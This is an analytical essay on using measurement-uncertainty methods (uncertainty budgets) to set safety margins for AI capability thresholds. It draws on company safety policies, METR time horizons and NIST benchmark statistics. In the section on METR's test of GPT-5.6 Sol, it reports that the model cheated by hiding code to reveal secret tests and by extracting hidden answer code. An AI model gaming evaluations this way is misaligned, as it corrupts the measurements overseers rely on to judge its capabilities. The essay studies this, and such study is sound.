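Anthropic rewrote the policy as version 3.0 in February 2026. The latest version, 3.4 (Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2026), has been in force since 8 July and sets no fixed buffer. The company says it cannot yet specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. It now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and analyses individual models in between if they are significantly more capable than those already covered. In each report it must estimate the risk that remains from each threat after its safeguards, and discuss whether it believes a model has crossed a threshold and why.

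One threshold is still defined with numbers. Anthropic will count AI research as automated if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if it sees or expects AI progress at twice the normal rate, plausibly because of automated research. These figures set the threshold but no margin below it. The company says it might be sensible to add earlier thresholds, perhaps easier to measure, with milder safeguards.

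Under the 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic could rule out both of its AI research thresholds by showing that a model fell short of an easier checkpoint, the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that take two to eight hours. Task length can be measured in hours, much like a time horizon. But Anthropic defined the thresholds in words, the lower one as the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher, and how far the checkpoint lay below them was unknown.

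Outsiders can read more under the new rules, but the public reports contain redactions. Anthropic requires an external review only when a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and omits information an outside researcher would need. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has oversight duties, can also request one. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describes the reports as valuable for transparency, though they still rely largely on self-reporting.

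### When a developer cannot rule a capability out

Developers can also handle doubt by treating a model as having passed a capability threshold when a test is inconclusive. Anthropic's 2025 rules called for this if full testing could not show that a model was sufficiently below the threshold. The company would then apply the stronger safeguards and check that the model did not need even stronger ones. Anthropic activated its stronger safeguards for some models in May 2025. That July, OpenAI similarly treated its ChatGPT agent as "High" in biology and chemistry, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the system met the definition.

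This practice puts the burden of proof on the developer. Applied to Bell's string, it would mean rejecting any piece whose range of plausible lengths extended past the limit. It works well when testers have a realistic idea of how wrong they could be. If they have overlooked a weakness in their test, they will rule a capability out too easily, and nothing in the practice will reveal the error.

Ruling something out also requires a standard of confidence. Two developers with identical evidence could reach opposite conclusions if one wanted to be 95 percent sure and the other 99.9 percent. Anthropic's rule depended on whether a model was "sufficiently" far below a threshold, but it gave no figure.

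In February 2026, Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the lower AI research threshold, but said that confidently ruling the threshold out was becoming increasingly difficult and needed assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". The company had already promised to publish a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, and it published one for Opus 4.6. It therefore took one of the precautions that the threshold would have required, even though it judged the model to be below it.

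### What the EU code asks for

Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code have to submit their safety frameworks to the EU AI Office. The code's July 2025 Safety and Security Chapter requires them to include a safety margin when deciding whether a risk is acceptable.

The margin has to allow for three kinds of uncertainty: about the sources of risk, such as capability gained after the assessment; about the assessment itself, such as weak elicitation or the past accuracy of similar assessments; and about safeguards that people might get around. These could almost serve as the headings of an uncertainty budget. Considering past accuracy resembles a laboratory's use of its own earlier comparisons.

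The safeguards item, by contrast, would belong in a budget for risk rather than capability, because how easily people can get around a filter affects the risk a model poses but not what the model can do. The code requires a margin appropriate to the risk, but lets the developer decide how large it should be and how to combine the three kinds of uncertainty.

### A proposal with numbers

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes that AI companies meet larger "buffers" for riskier systems that they run internally. The idea comes from Basel III, the international rules that made banks hold more capital against riskier assets after the 2008 financial crisis. Mehta's buffers consist of extra testing, audits and limits on what a system may do, rather than a gap below a capability threshold. The paper is relevant here because it turns uncertain inputs into a number and makes the strictness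 of the requirement depend on the uncertainty.

The main measure estimates how much damage a model could do if its aims went wrong. It multiplies the model's effective training compute by two factors between 0 and 1, one for how autonomously the model can act and one for how many systems and users it can reach. Mehta works through an invented model:

| Input | Estimate | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Effective training compute | 3 × 10²⁶ operations | none |
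| Autonomy | 0.70 | 0.55 to 0.85 |
| Reach | 0.15 | 0.10 to 0.25 |
| **Product** | **3.15 × 10²⁵** | **upper end 6.4 × 10²⁵** |

The strictest tier in the example starts at 5 × 10²⁵. The estimate is below that, but Mehta uses the upper end of the interval, which is above it, so the model falls in the strictest tier. The autonomy interval is wide because the fictional developer disclosed only some of what its system can access. Companies that disclose less therefore face stricter requirements. None of the company rules above ties the size of a margin so directly to how much is unknown, although treating a model as over the threshold when in doubt has a similar effect at the boundary.

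Unlike the GUM's combining rule, Mehta's assumes that autonomy and reach are both at their maximum, the most cautious choice the intervals allow. If every value within each interval were equally likely and the two factors were independent, the product would have only about a 12 percent chance of exceeding the 5 × 10²⁵ boundary and a 95 percent chance of being below about 5.5 × 10²⁵. A rule based on that 95 percent figure would put this model in the same tier but would leave a slightly less capable one below the boundary, so the choice of rule can matter as much as the inputs.

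Mehta calls all the thresholds illustrative, reports no experiments, and does not say what level of confidence the intervals represent. Companies would also have a reason to pick favourable values, as banks have done when using their own models to calculate risk, and so would a developer filling in its own margin budget. Basel responded with a floor, which requires a bank's own figure to be at least 72.5 percent of the figure from a standard method. For AI, Mehta suggests standard tables for scoring autonomy and reach, publication of both the company's score and the standard one, and third-party audits. Mehta also concedes that a critic could say the scheme's apparent rigour gives false assurance, and replies that pilot exercises should calibrate the measures before anyone relies on them.

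### How the rules compare

| Source of the margin | Components listed? | A number for each? | Combining rule stated? | Could an outsider recompute it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, 2026 | In part: growth before the next assessment, with likely enhancements included in the test | No | No | No |
| Anthropic, 2023–24 (history) | One overall buffer in its later accounts | One total, 6× | None in its later accounts | No; Anthropic could not predict the buffer with confidence |
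| Anthropic, 2024–25 (history) | In part: scaling and later enhancement | Only triggers for retesting, 4× or six months | No; in doubt, act as if over | No |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Left to each Risk Report | No | No | Readers can check the published reasoning, with redactions |
| EU code, 2025 | Yes, by kind | No | No | Not from the code |
| Mehta's proposal, 2026 | Yes | Yes, with intervals for two of three | Yes, multiply the upper ends | The sum, yes; the scores for autonomy and reach, not yet |

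None of these is an uncertainty budget in the GUM's sense. Mehta's worked example comes nearest, but it concerns a different quantity.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the independent assessment that gave one company's explanation of its safety buffer 25 percent, found similar gaps across the industry in December 2025. It scored twelve companies on 65 criteria taken from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Total scores ranged from 8 to 34 percent, with a median of 18. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate. The median was 17 percent in risk analysis and evaluation, which includes thresholds and their margins. A company that matched the best commitment made by any company on each criterion would still have scored only 39 percent in this area, less than in any other.

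The grading covers written commitments, so a company may do better or worse in practice, and the scores involve judgment. The grading also predates the current versions from Google DeepMind and Anthropic. But the paper gives a reason to want margins in writing. Without a stated tolerance for risk, outsiders have nothing to compare a weakened rule with.

Better reporting would help with the last column of the table. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), written after consulting 23 experts, sets out what a company should publish about its chemical and biological tests. Its checklist includes the results that would rule a capability in or out, the number of test runs, a measure of uncertainty, the elicitation methods, predictions of near-term performance and any notable disagreement about what the results mean. An outsider with all of this could estimate several lines of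 a budget, including the scatter between runs. For details that would help people build weapons, *STREAM* recommends disclosure to an independent body that then vouches for the test. It also notes that even a very detailed report may not let others repeat a test, since the test may rely on private versions of a model.

### The case for judgment

The companies' best argument against a precise buffer is that nobody knows enough to set one. When Anthropic dropped the sixfold figure, it explained that the science of evaluation was "not currently mature enough to make confident predictions" about how large a buffer to require. It had found that specific methods went out of date as research moved on. Tests written in advance could miss new risks, or be triggered by capabilities far below the level of real concern. Its most accurate tests changed so often that it was impractical to ask its board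 to approve them beforehand. Testing every three months also pushed teams to run frequent evaluations when they could have been improving them.

When it introduced version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models now pass most of the quick tests, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but these tests are too weak to show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a longer trial in a real laboratory, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because stronger models had come out by the time the study ended.

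These are good reasons to distrust a single fixed number, especially one that nobody can test, but weaker reasons to publish no numbers at all. Type B entries can rest on judgment, and Anthropic was already asking its staff for informal estimates of how scaling would change their results. Anthropic would claim no more knowledge by writing those estimates down with honest ranges than by using them unwritten. However, readers might mistake a rough figure for a measured one, and large uncertainties on most lines of the budget might produce a margin too wide for any company to accept.

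Some of the ambiguity also comes from how capability levels are defined. Anthropic found its levels far more ambiguous than it had expected. A model reaches one of them if it can "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make a weapon. Neither that phrase nor OpenAI's "meaningful help" has a unit of measurement, so a developer could not say how far a model was from such a level, however precisely it measured the model's score on a set of biology questions.

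## What quantity would an AI capability budget be about?

The GUM mainly covers measurands with "an essentially unique value", and a phrase such as "significantly help" does not define such a quantity. A developer therefore has to decide what it is measuring before it can estimate how wrong the measurement might be. AI evaluators have several quantities to choose from, but each leaves some detail unspecified that can change the result.

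### When one name covers many values

Besides temperature and air pressure, the definition of the steel bar's length may have to specify how the bar is supported. No definition is complete, because a full description would take an infinite amount of information, but the details left out often make no difference.

Details missing from a measurand's definition sometimes make a difference. In another of JCGM's examples, the measurand is the thickness of a sheet of material at a given temperature. Someone measures it at one spot with a micrometer, then corrects for the instrument's calibration, the temperature and the slight squeeze of the jaws. The sheet may be thicker at another spot, and that value fits the definition equally well, because the definition doesn't say where to measure. The measurer can estimate the spread by measuring in many places, and has to enter it in the budget if it is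 large enough to matter. JCGM calls this an "intrinsic" uncertainty. A fuller definition, such as the thickness at the centre, can reduce it, but a better micrometer cannot.

Vague definitions also make laboratories get different results for what looks like the same quantity. According to *Titanic overconfidence* (2026), a paper on measurement in chip manufacturing, the "linewidth" of a feature on a chip could mean its width at the top, its width at the bottom or an average, and different instruments measure different ones. When national metrology institutes compare results, they try to agree on a definition and then correct each result to match it.

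### Scores and success rates

The simplest candidate for an AI measurand is the score on a fixed test. Fixing the questions doesn't fully define this measurand, because the score also depends on the harness, the software that passes the model its tasks, manages its working memory and gives it tools. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model released in September 2026, reports that the model scored 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that this score relied on a specialised harness and that the model scored 62.7 percent with the test's neutral harness. Both scores are correct if the definition of the measurand includes the harness used.

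Naming the harness would fix that, but the score would still be a proxy. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), by researchers at Google DeepMind, explains that developers use proxies, such as multiple-choice questions about making a pathogen, because nobody can ethically test whether an amateur could build a biological weapon with a model's help. JCGM would call the quiz score the realised quantity, the thing actually measured, and would have the measurer correct for the difference between it and the measurand. Known physics gives the correction for the squeezed sheet, but nobody knows how to convert a quiz score into an amateur's chance of success.

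A success rate over a wider class of tasks comes closer to what people care about. The Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) describes such rates, which OpenAI published for its own researchers' use of AI agents. The agents succeeded at 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. The rate was 79 percent for monitoring training runs but 25 percent for writing code for the systems that run finished models. The overall rate therefore depends on the mix of tasks, just as the measured thickness of the sheet depends on where one measures. If half the work were monitoring and half were this coding, the overall rate would be 52 percent, and a different mix would change it even if the agents stayed the same.

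OpenAI warned that the mix of tasks might have changed, because staff may give agents different work as the models improve. A developer could fix the mix, as statisticians fix a basket of goods to calculate a price index. It would then have to decide whose work the mix should represent, because a novice who wants to do harm has different tasks from an OpenAI researcher.

### Time horizons

The time horizon is measured in hours and has no built-in maximum, whereas a test score cannot exceed 100 percent. It still needs a stated success rate, which METR usually sets at 50 percent.

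*Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results*, by Irregular, a company that evaluates AI for security risks, suggests finding the difficulty at which success falls to a preset rate, for example 10 percent. A low rate can make sense for misuse, because an attacker may be able to try again. If attempts were independent and the attacker could recognise a success, a 10 percent chance per attempt would become about 65 percent over ten attempts. Irregular accepts that reducing the curve of success against difficulty to one number loses information. JCGM's rule is to treat a phenomenon that depends on a parameter as a set of measurands, which here would mean reporting horizons at several success rates.

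The definition also has to name the tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's time-horizon work in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, in this update, GPT-6 Astra and other recent models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Yet agents at OpenAI were failing more than half the time on tasks of two to four hours. The gap is roughly tenfold, though the two figures may cover different models and OpenAI's staff chose their own tasks.

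Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR's horizon measures performance on a benchmark and greatly overstates what AI can do in real research. He attributes this to a selection effect, because tests that a computer can mark favour clear-cut tasks. METR has begun to address this. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the November update added more open-ended work, and that METR's staff judged no AI-designed evaluation useful. A horizon on checkable software tasks and a horizon on everyday research are both legitimate measurands, but an uncertainty budget for one gives little information about the other.

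### One model, three horizons

Even with the success rate and the tasks fixed, evaluators have to decide what counts as a success. METR (2026) faced this question in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. METR defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task disallowed. In one case the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's secret tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

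METR calculated the 50 percent time horizon in three ways. Each amounts to a different guess about what the model would have done if it had been unable to cheat.

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval | Implied guess: would the model have solved the task honestly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Never |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | As often as in the runs that remain |
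| Successes | Over 270 hours | Outside the test's reliable range | Always |

Changing the rule from "failure" to "success" moves the estimate by more than the full width of the statistical interval. Under METR's usual rule, the interval runs from 5 to 40 hours, a factor of eight, or three doublings. The rule change raises the estimate from 11.3 hours to at least 270, a factor of 24, or about 4.6 doublings.

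The GUM's methods can include the choice of scoring rule in an uncertainty budget. Suppose an evaluator wants to know the horizon without cheating and believes only that it lies between 11.3 and 270 hours. A rectangular distribution over that range, which is 4.6 doublings wide, has a standard uncertainty of 4.6/√12, or 1.3 doublings. The statistical interval, treated as normal, gives about 0.8 doublings. The scoring rule would then account for about three quarters of the combined variance, and running the same tests again would not reduce the scoring rule's contribution.

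The comparison has limits. When METR left out the cheating runs, it had no data for several informative long tasks, and the resulting interval is so wide that statistical error outweighs the effect of the choice of rule. The 270-hour figure is also an extrapolation, because the longest tasks take people about a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. METR considered none of the three figures robust. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art.

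The right rule for scoring cheating depends on the harm in question. If the worry is that AI will automate research, a model that fakes its results has not done the research, so failure is the sensible score. If the worry is cyberattacks, breaking into a hidden test suite is evidence of the dangerous skill. Even with a rule chosen in advance, the score may still depend on the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks, which METR believes affect how often a model cheats.

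### What a determined attacker could get

Developers fear what someone else might do with a model, so the measurand closest to their concern is the greatest capability that a specified attacker could get from it with specified resources by a specified date. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* defines elicitation in nearly these terms, as finding the score that represents the full capability someone could probably reach with as much fine-tuning, prompting and extra computation as a motivated bad actor would use.

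This leaves the amount of effort undefined. Testers can always find another way to improve a model's performance, so the researchers see "no clear boundary" at which to stop. Testers could put in more and better effort than any attacker would, but the researchers think this is probably too conservative and a poor use of time. They leave the right amount as an open question. The amount matters a great deal. They cite Glazunov and Brand (2024), who improved performance on a cybersecurity benchmark up to twentyfold with techniques such as giving models tools and having them reason step by step.

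Someone has to choose where that boundary lies, because testing cannot settle it, just as a micrometer cannot settle where on the sheet to measure. To use invented numbers, a developer could specify five skilled people with three months and a million dollars of computation, working without access to the model's internal parameters, before 1 March. Each of these conditions removes some of the intrinsic uncertainty. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* discusses a company that promises to match its elicitation resources to those of likely attackers and lists its techniques. The paper scores this promise at 75 percent and recommends adding the missing details, such as what resources the company assumes attackers have and how much computation it spends on fine-tuning.

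Two difficulties would remain even with a full definition. The measurand is a maximum, so an honest test can usually establish only a lower bound. It also lies in the future. JCGM allows a measurement result to be conceptual and based on hypothetical data, but this allowance is meant for the design and theoretical analysis of experiments, not for forecasts of what strangers will do.

### Having a capability or not

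Many safety policies classify a model as having or lacking a capability, without using a quantity. The international vocabulary of metrology calls such a category a nominal property, like the colour of a paint sample, because it has no magnitude, and states that measurement does not apply to it. A standard deviation for "no" would be meaningless. Ordered levels such as "High" and "Critical" are slightly better. The vocabulary accepts them as ordinal quantities, like Rockwell hardness, but differences between them have no physical meaning, so nobody can say that a model is half a level below "Critical".

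*A metrological framework for uncertainty evaluation in machine learning classification models* replaces the value and standard deviation with a probability for each category. An evaluator might report, for example, a 90 percent probability that a model lacks a capability and a 10 percent probability that it has it. The paper compares seven statistics that summarize such probabilities as a single uncertainty figure. All seven are flawed for safety decisions because, with two categories, they give the same figure for a 10 percent chance of danger as for a 90 percent chance, since both are equally far from certainty. A developer should therefore report the probabilities themselves, and the paper also recommends using all of them in any later calculation.

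AI evaluators would still need a basis for the probabilities. The paper's main example is the classification of satellite images into forest, cropland, grassland and settlements, and the results could be checked against nearly 190,000 labelled pixels. Evaluators have no comparable collection of AI models known to have or lack a dangerous capability, so their 10 percent would be a judgment.

Evaluators can often do better by measuring a quantity and converting the result to a category at the end. A laboratory measures the concentration of mercury in water, compares it with a legal limit and gives the probability that the sample complies. The GUM suite covers this kind of decision. The standard treatment assumes the limit is fixed, but *A metrological framework* notes that a threshold derived from experience adds its own uncertainty, as many capability thresholds would. Google DeepMind's researchers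 likewise prefer tests that show gradual improvement, such as milestones within a long task, to pass-or-fail tests.

### What stands in for the metre

Bell could rely on her tape because it had a calibration certificate. The laboratory that issues such a certificate compares the tape with a more accurate standard, which another laboratory has compared with a more accurate one, and so on back to the definition of the metre. A result is traceable if an unbroken chain of such comparisons, each with a known uncertainty, links it to a stated reference.

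A time horizon in hours is not traceable, although the hour itself is as traceable as the metre. METR rates the difficulty of its tasks by how long human testers took to finish them, so the scale depends on who the testers were. Newsroom America describes the human times for the much longer tasks in the November update as estimates. Elicitation has no common reference either. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, thinks the field still has to establish shared practices, with common tools and norms.

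When a property's value comes from comparison with reference data or another reference material, ISO's fallback is to name that reference in the documentation, according to *A metrological framework*. For a time horizon, the developer would name the version of the task suite, the harness, the scoring rule and the people who supplied the human times.

Stating a result relative to an agreed reference can make it look more precise. JCGM describes a voltage standard whose relative uncertainty is 4 parts in 10 million when expressed in volts, but 20 times smaller when expressed against an agreed reference value, because the measurand is then a ratio to that reference. Similarly, two developers who use the same task suite may be able to compare their models quite closely without either knowing how the suite relates to a real attack. If a capability threshold concerns real attacks, the budget has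 to include the uncertainty in that relationship.

It may also be too early to settle on the hour as the unit. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that the right units and categories are not always known in advance, and that researchers need a systematic way to create them. It predicts that measuring AI behaviour will have more in common with psychological testing than with physics. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) finds that current methods of assessing AI risk generally lack standardisation, repeatability and precision, and predicts that better metrology will reduce the need for large safety margins.

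### An equation in doublings

For software and AI research, where the length of a task is a meaningful scale, a developer could build its capability margin on this measurement model:

log2 H = log2 h + E + P + r × Δt

The logarithm to base 2 counts doublings, so one hour is 0, two hours is 1 and eight hours is 3.

| Symbol | Meaning | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| H | Time horizon of the strongest version in use just before the next assessment | Hours |
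| h | Time horizon measured today | Hours |
| E | Elicitation shortfall | Doublings |
| P | Post-release enhancement | Doublings |
| r | Growth rate | Doublings per month |
| Δt | Time until the next assessment | Months |

H is the measurand. A full definition would specify a success rate, a named task suite and harness, a scoring rule, an attacker with stated resources, and a date. The equation is a proposal in the GUM's form, not an established formula.

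Without logarithms, the same model is a product, H = h × 2^E × 2^P × 2^(r × Δt), because each effect multiplies the horizon. Suppose h is two hours and the shortfall, later enhancement and growth are each one doubling. (These round numbers are illustrative, not estimates.) Multiplying gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 hours, and adding gives 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4 doublings above one hour, which is also 16 hours. The measured horizon is a factor of four below the eight-hour threshold used earlier, but the allowances come to a factor of eight.

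In the additive form, the sensitivity coefficients of log2 h, E and P are all 1. The coefficient of r is Δt, so a developer that retests every six months multiplies any error in its growth rate by six. The log scale also suits the data. METR estimated a horizon of 162 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with an interval from 75 to 350 minutes. The upper end is more than twice as far from the estimate as the lower end in minutes, but both ends are 1.1 doublings away.

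The same equation can include yes-or-no uncertainties. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that users will get a tool that adds one doubling, and otherwise nothing changes. Under the method in *A metrological framework*, this possibility contributes 0.3 doublings to P, with a standard uncertainty of √(0.3 × 0.7), or about 0.46 doublings.

The additive form is wrong when the effects interact. Suppose that careful fine-tuning and a clever prompt each double the horizon by unlocking the same ability. Using both may only double it, but the equation would count two doublings if one appeared under E and the other under P. If a set of tools doubles the horizon of today's model but quadruples that of a stronger successor, P also depends on growth, and the equation needs an extra term for the interaction between them. Interacting effects make the sum itself wrong, whereas correlated errors change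 its uncertainty.

H also refers to the strongest version in use, which may not be the one that has received all the enhancements. People may have spent months improving a released model while its successor has been available for only a week. H is then the larger of two horizons, one for the old model with its enhancements and one for the new model with very few, and adding both allowances in full would overstate it. The equation fails for a model that completes no tasks, since zero has no logarithm. It also assumes capability grows smoothly at the rate r, so the estimate would be too low if a missing skill arrived all at once.

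## Which sources of doubt can repeated testing measure?

In that equation, h, today's measured time horizon, is the easiest term to measure repeatedly. Four things can change it from one test to the next: random variation between the model's attempts, the choice of tasks, the tools and prompts around the model, and the people or programs that grade the results. Each can have a Type A entry in the budget only if the evaluator varies it. Running the same tasks a thousand times with the same tools, prompts and grader gives a very good estimate of the random variation between attempts but no information about the other three.

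### Runs and tasks

AI models generate text partly at random, so a model may complete a task on one run and fail it on the next. Some tasks are also easier for a model than others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes both effects for GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take a skilled person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded on every run for about a third, failed on every run for about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

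Suppose "sometimes" means half the time, so that the overall success rate is 50 percent. The variance of one attempt at a randomly chosen task is then 0.25, of which 0.167 comes from differences between tasks and 0.083 from luck within them. For an evaluator who tries T tasks R times each, the standard uncertainty of the measured success rate follows from

u² = 0.167/T + 0.083/(T × R)

| Tasks | Runs per task | Total runs | Standard uncertainty |
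|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 20 | 11.2 points |
| 20 | 6 | 120 | 9.5 points |
| 20 | 100 | 2,000 | 9.2 points |
| 120 | 1 | 120 | 4.6 points |

Repeating the same tasks reduces only the uncertainty that comes from chance variation between runs. With 20 tasks, the uncertainty cannot fall below 9.1 points, however many times the model attempts them. Using 120 runs on 120 different tasks instead of 20 halves the uncertainty.

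Statisticians call this a nested design, because each run belongs to one task. Running each task at least twice lets the evaluator separate the two variances. The scatter among runs of the same task measures luck. The scatter among task averages, after subtracting the luck that remains in those averages, measures how much the tasks differ. Treating six runs of 20 tasks as 120 independent trials would give an uncertainty of 4.6 points when the true figure is 9.5.

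The nesting can have more levels. The task suite that METR used until late 2026 had about 230 tasks in about 80 families of similar tasks, and a model that fails one task will often fail others in the same family. To calculate its intervals, METR (2026) draws families at random, then tasks within those families, then attempts within those tasks. It refits the time horizon to each redrawn data set and takes the interval from the spread of the results.

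The split between luck and task differences also affects how much an attacker gains by trying again. In the GPT-5 example, ten tries at each task would solve about 67 percent of the tasks, and further tries would add almost nothing. If every task instead had a 50 percent chance of success, the average would be the same, but ten tries would solve 99.9 percent of the tasks.

### A fixed benchmark or all questions like it

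*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) addresses the choice of test questions. The report, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in February 2026 as NIST AI 800-3, analyses 22 advanced language models on three public benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning problems) and Global-MMLU Lite (knowledge questions in many languages).

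Evaluators often report two different quantities as "accuracy". Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the exact questions in the benchmark. Generalized accuracy is its performance on all the questions that could have been included. In the example of 20 tasks with six runs each, the standard uncertainty is only 2.6 points for benchmark accuracy, because the tasks are fixed and only luck varies between runs, but 9.5 points for generalized accuracy. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, and NIST found such pairs. A capability margin needs generalized accuracy, because attackers won't limit themselves to the benchmark's questions.

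Evaluators commonly apply the Type A formula, s/√n, to the scores on a benchmark's questions. NIST's summary *New Report* compares this formula with two alternatives on GPQA-Diamond. For benchmark accuracy, the formula gave much wider intervals than a method that treats the questions as fixed, because the formula includes the uncertainty from choosing questions. For generalized accuracy, the formula was valid but gave the widest intervals. A method that used repeated trials of each question gave narrower ones, and a mixed model gave the narrowest. All the methods gave similar accuracy estimates.

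A mixed model combines fixed unknowns, such as each AI model's ability, with random ones, such as the difficulty of each question. A simple version is

ln[p/(1 − p)] = ability of the AI model − difficulty of the question

where p is the chance of a correct answer. The method assumes that the difficulties are random draws from one distribution, usually a normal one, and estimates its spread from the data. The narrower intervals depend on such assumptions. NIST says that evaluators can check some of them, and that the checks may also reveal flaws in the benchmark.

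NIST also used the mixed models to split the variance into variance between questions and variance within them. A set of models averaged about 83 percent on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, "Penguins in a Table" (word problems about small tables) and "Formal Fallacies" (judging whether an argument is valid). The models were more consistent when they repeated a penguin question than when they repeated a fallacy question, but their results varied more between penguin questions. By the formula above, an evaluator who wanted a better estimate for the penguin problems should write new questions, while repeat runs would help more for the fallacies.

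The estimated difficulties of GPQA-Diamond questions were only weakly related to the difficulty labels the question writers assigned. This matters for time horizons too, since METR calls human time a "very imperfect proxy" for how hard a task is for a model.

### Tools and prompts

An evaluator can run every task in each of several harnesses, or with several versions of the prompt, and measure how much the average score changes. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) took this approach, putting the same prompts to models repeatedly under different search settings and modalities and analysing the results with mixed-effects models. The mixed-effects models included a random term for each prompt, so that repeated answers to one prompt did not count as independent evidence.

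Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The AI agents often coped well with real faults, such as a service timing out, but could fail or act differently when the same instruction was reworded.

Suppose a model scores 40, 50 and 60 percent in three harnesses. The standard deviation is 10 points, so an uncertainty budget would give the average a standard uncertainty of 10/√3, or 5.8 points. The 95 percent interval extends 25 points either side of the average, because three harnesses give only two degrees of freedom, too few for a good estimate of the variation between them.

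The calculation also assumes that the three harnesses are a random sample, which is rarely true. METR chooses a harness for each model after trying it on a small set of development tasks, then uses it for the full test. Testing with one harness can't show how much scores vary between harnesses, so the evaluator must either name the harness in the definition of the measurand or make a Type B entry for it. If the measurand is what a determined attacker could achieve, the average is the wrong figure, because the attacker would use the best harness available. The best of the three scored 60 percent, and any allowance for a better one belongs under the elicitation shortfall.

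### Graders

Many evaluators use a language model, called an LLM judge, to grade another model's answers. Grading the same answers again shows how consistent the judge is but not whether it is right, because a judge that is too generous will probably inflate the scores each time. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) describes statistical tests on raw judge scores as the most dangerous of the analysis methods it reviews. It offers tests that correct for the judge's bias when people have also graded some of the answers.

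An LLM judge's bias can be corrected in the same way as the bends in Bell's string. Suppose that the judge passes 50 percent of 1,000 answers to different questions. People then grade 100 answers that the judge has also graded, and find that it passed ten bad answers and failed two good ones. The judge's success rate is therefore about 8 points too high, and the corrected rate is 42 percent. The standard uncertainty is only 1.6 points for the judge's average, but 3.4 points for the correction. Having people check more answers would reduce the total uncertainty, but having the judge grade another 1,000 would hardly change it.

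The answer key can also be wrong. Princeton researchers found that grading errors in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, made some agents look overconfident when they had solved the task. When the researchers used only tasks without known grading errors, almost every agent scored better at predicting its own failures.

At METR, software and people flag runs that may involve cheating, and several human reviewers then decide the scores. If the reviewers also scored the same runs independently, their disagreements would provide a Type A entry in the uncertainty budget, but that entry would leave out the effect of the scoring rule they share.

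### What evaluators report

NIST's draft guidance, AI 800-2, covers how to run benchmark tests on language models. According to Princeton University, the draft calls on evaluators to define their objective, document the test settings, quantify uncertainty, and qualify their claims. It identifies the randomness in a model's answers and the choice of test questions as two sources of variation that add together. It suggests looking at results for individual questions as well as totals, and warns that an analysis may leave out the effects of prompt format and the test environment.

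The draft's advice on statistics draws on NIST's Technical Note 1900, a general guide to measurement uncertainty, so metrology already has some influence on AI testing. Princeton's researchers would also have evaluators report how much each task's result varies between runs and when the instructions are reworded. The draft offers no full method for an uncertainty budget, but NIST's report on ARIA 0.1, a pilot AI evaluation, lists "capturing and propagating measurement uncertainty" among the methods NIST is still developing.

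Developers' reports usually omit the information such an analysis needs. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) reviewed nine public documents from AI developers. Only one result gave both the exact number of harmful outcomes and the exact number of trials, and no document described how much the trials depended on one another.

Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's report on its model Claude 2, in which four of 328 prompts were flagged. That implies a 95 percent interval of 0.33 to 3.09 percent for the share of prompts that would be flagged. But Anthropic sampled five answers to each prompt and did not report how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful. The share of harmful answers is more relevant, because users receive answers, and it cannot be calculated from the report.

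### METR's interval in doublings

In May 2026, METR added Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, to its tracker, with a 95 percent interval of 8.5 to 55 hours for its time horizon. The upper end is 6.5 times the lower end, or 2.69 doublings. A 95 percent interval of a normal distribution is 3.92 standard deviations wide, so if the horizon is roughly normal on the log scale, its standard uncertainty is 2.69/3.92, or about 0.69 doublings. A developer could use this figure as the standard uncertainty of log2 h in the equation.

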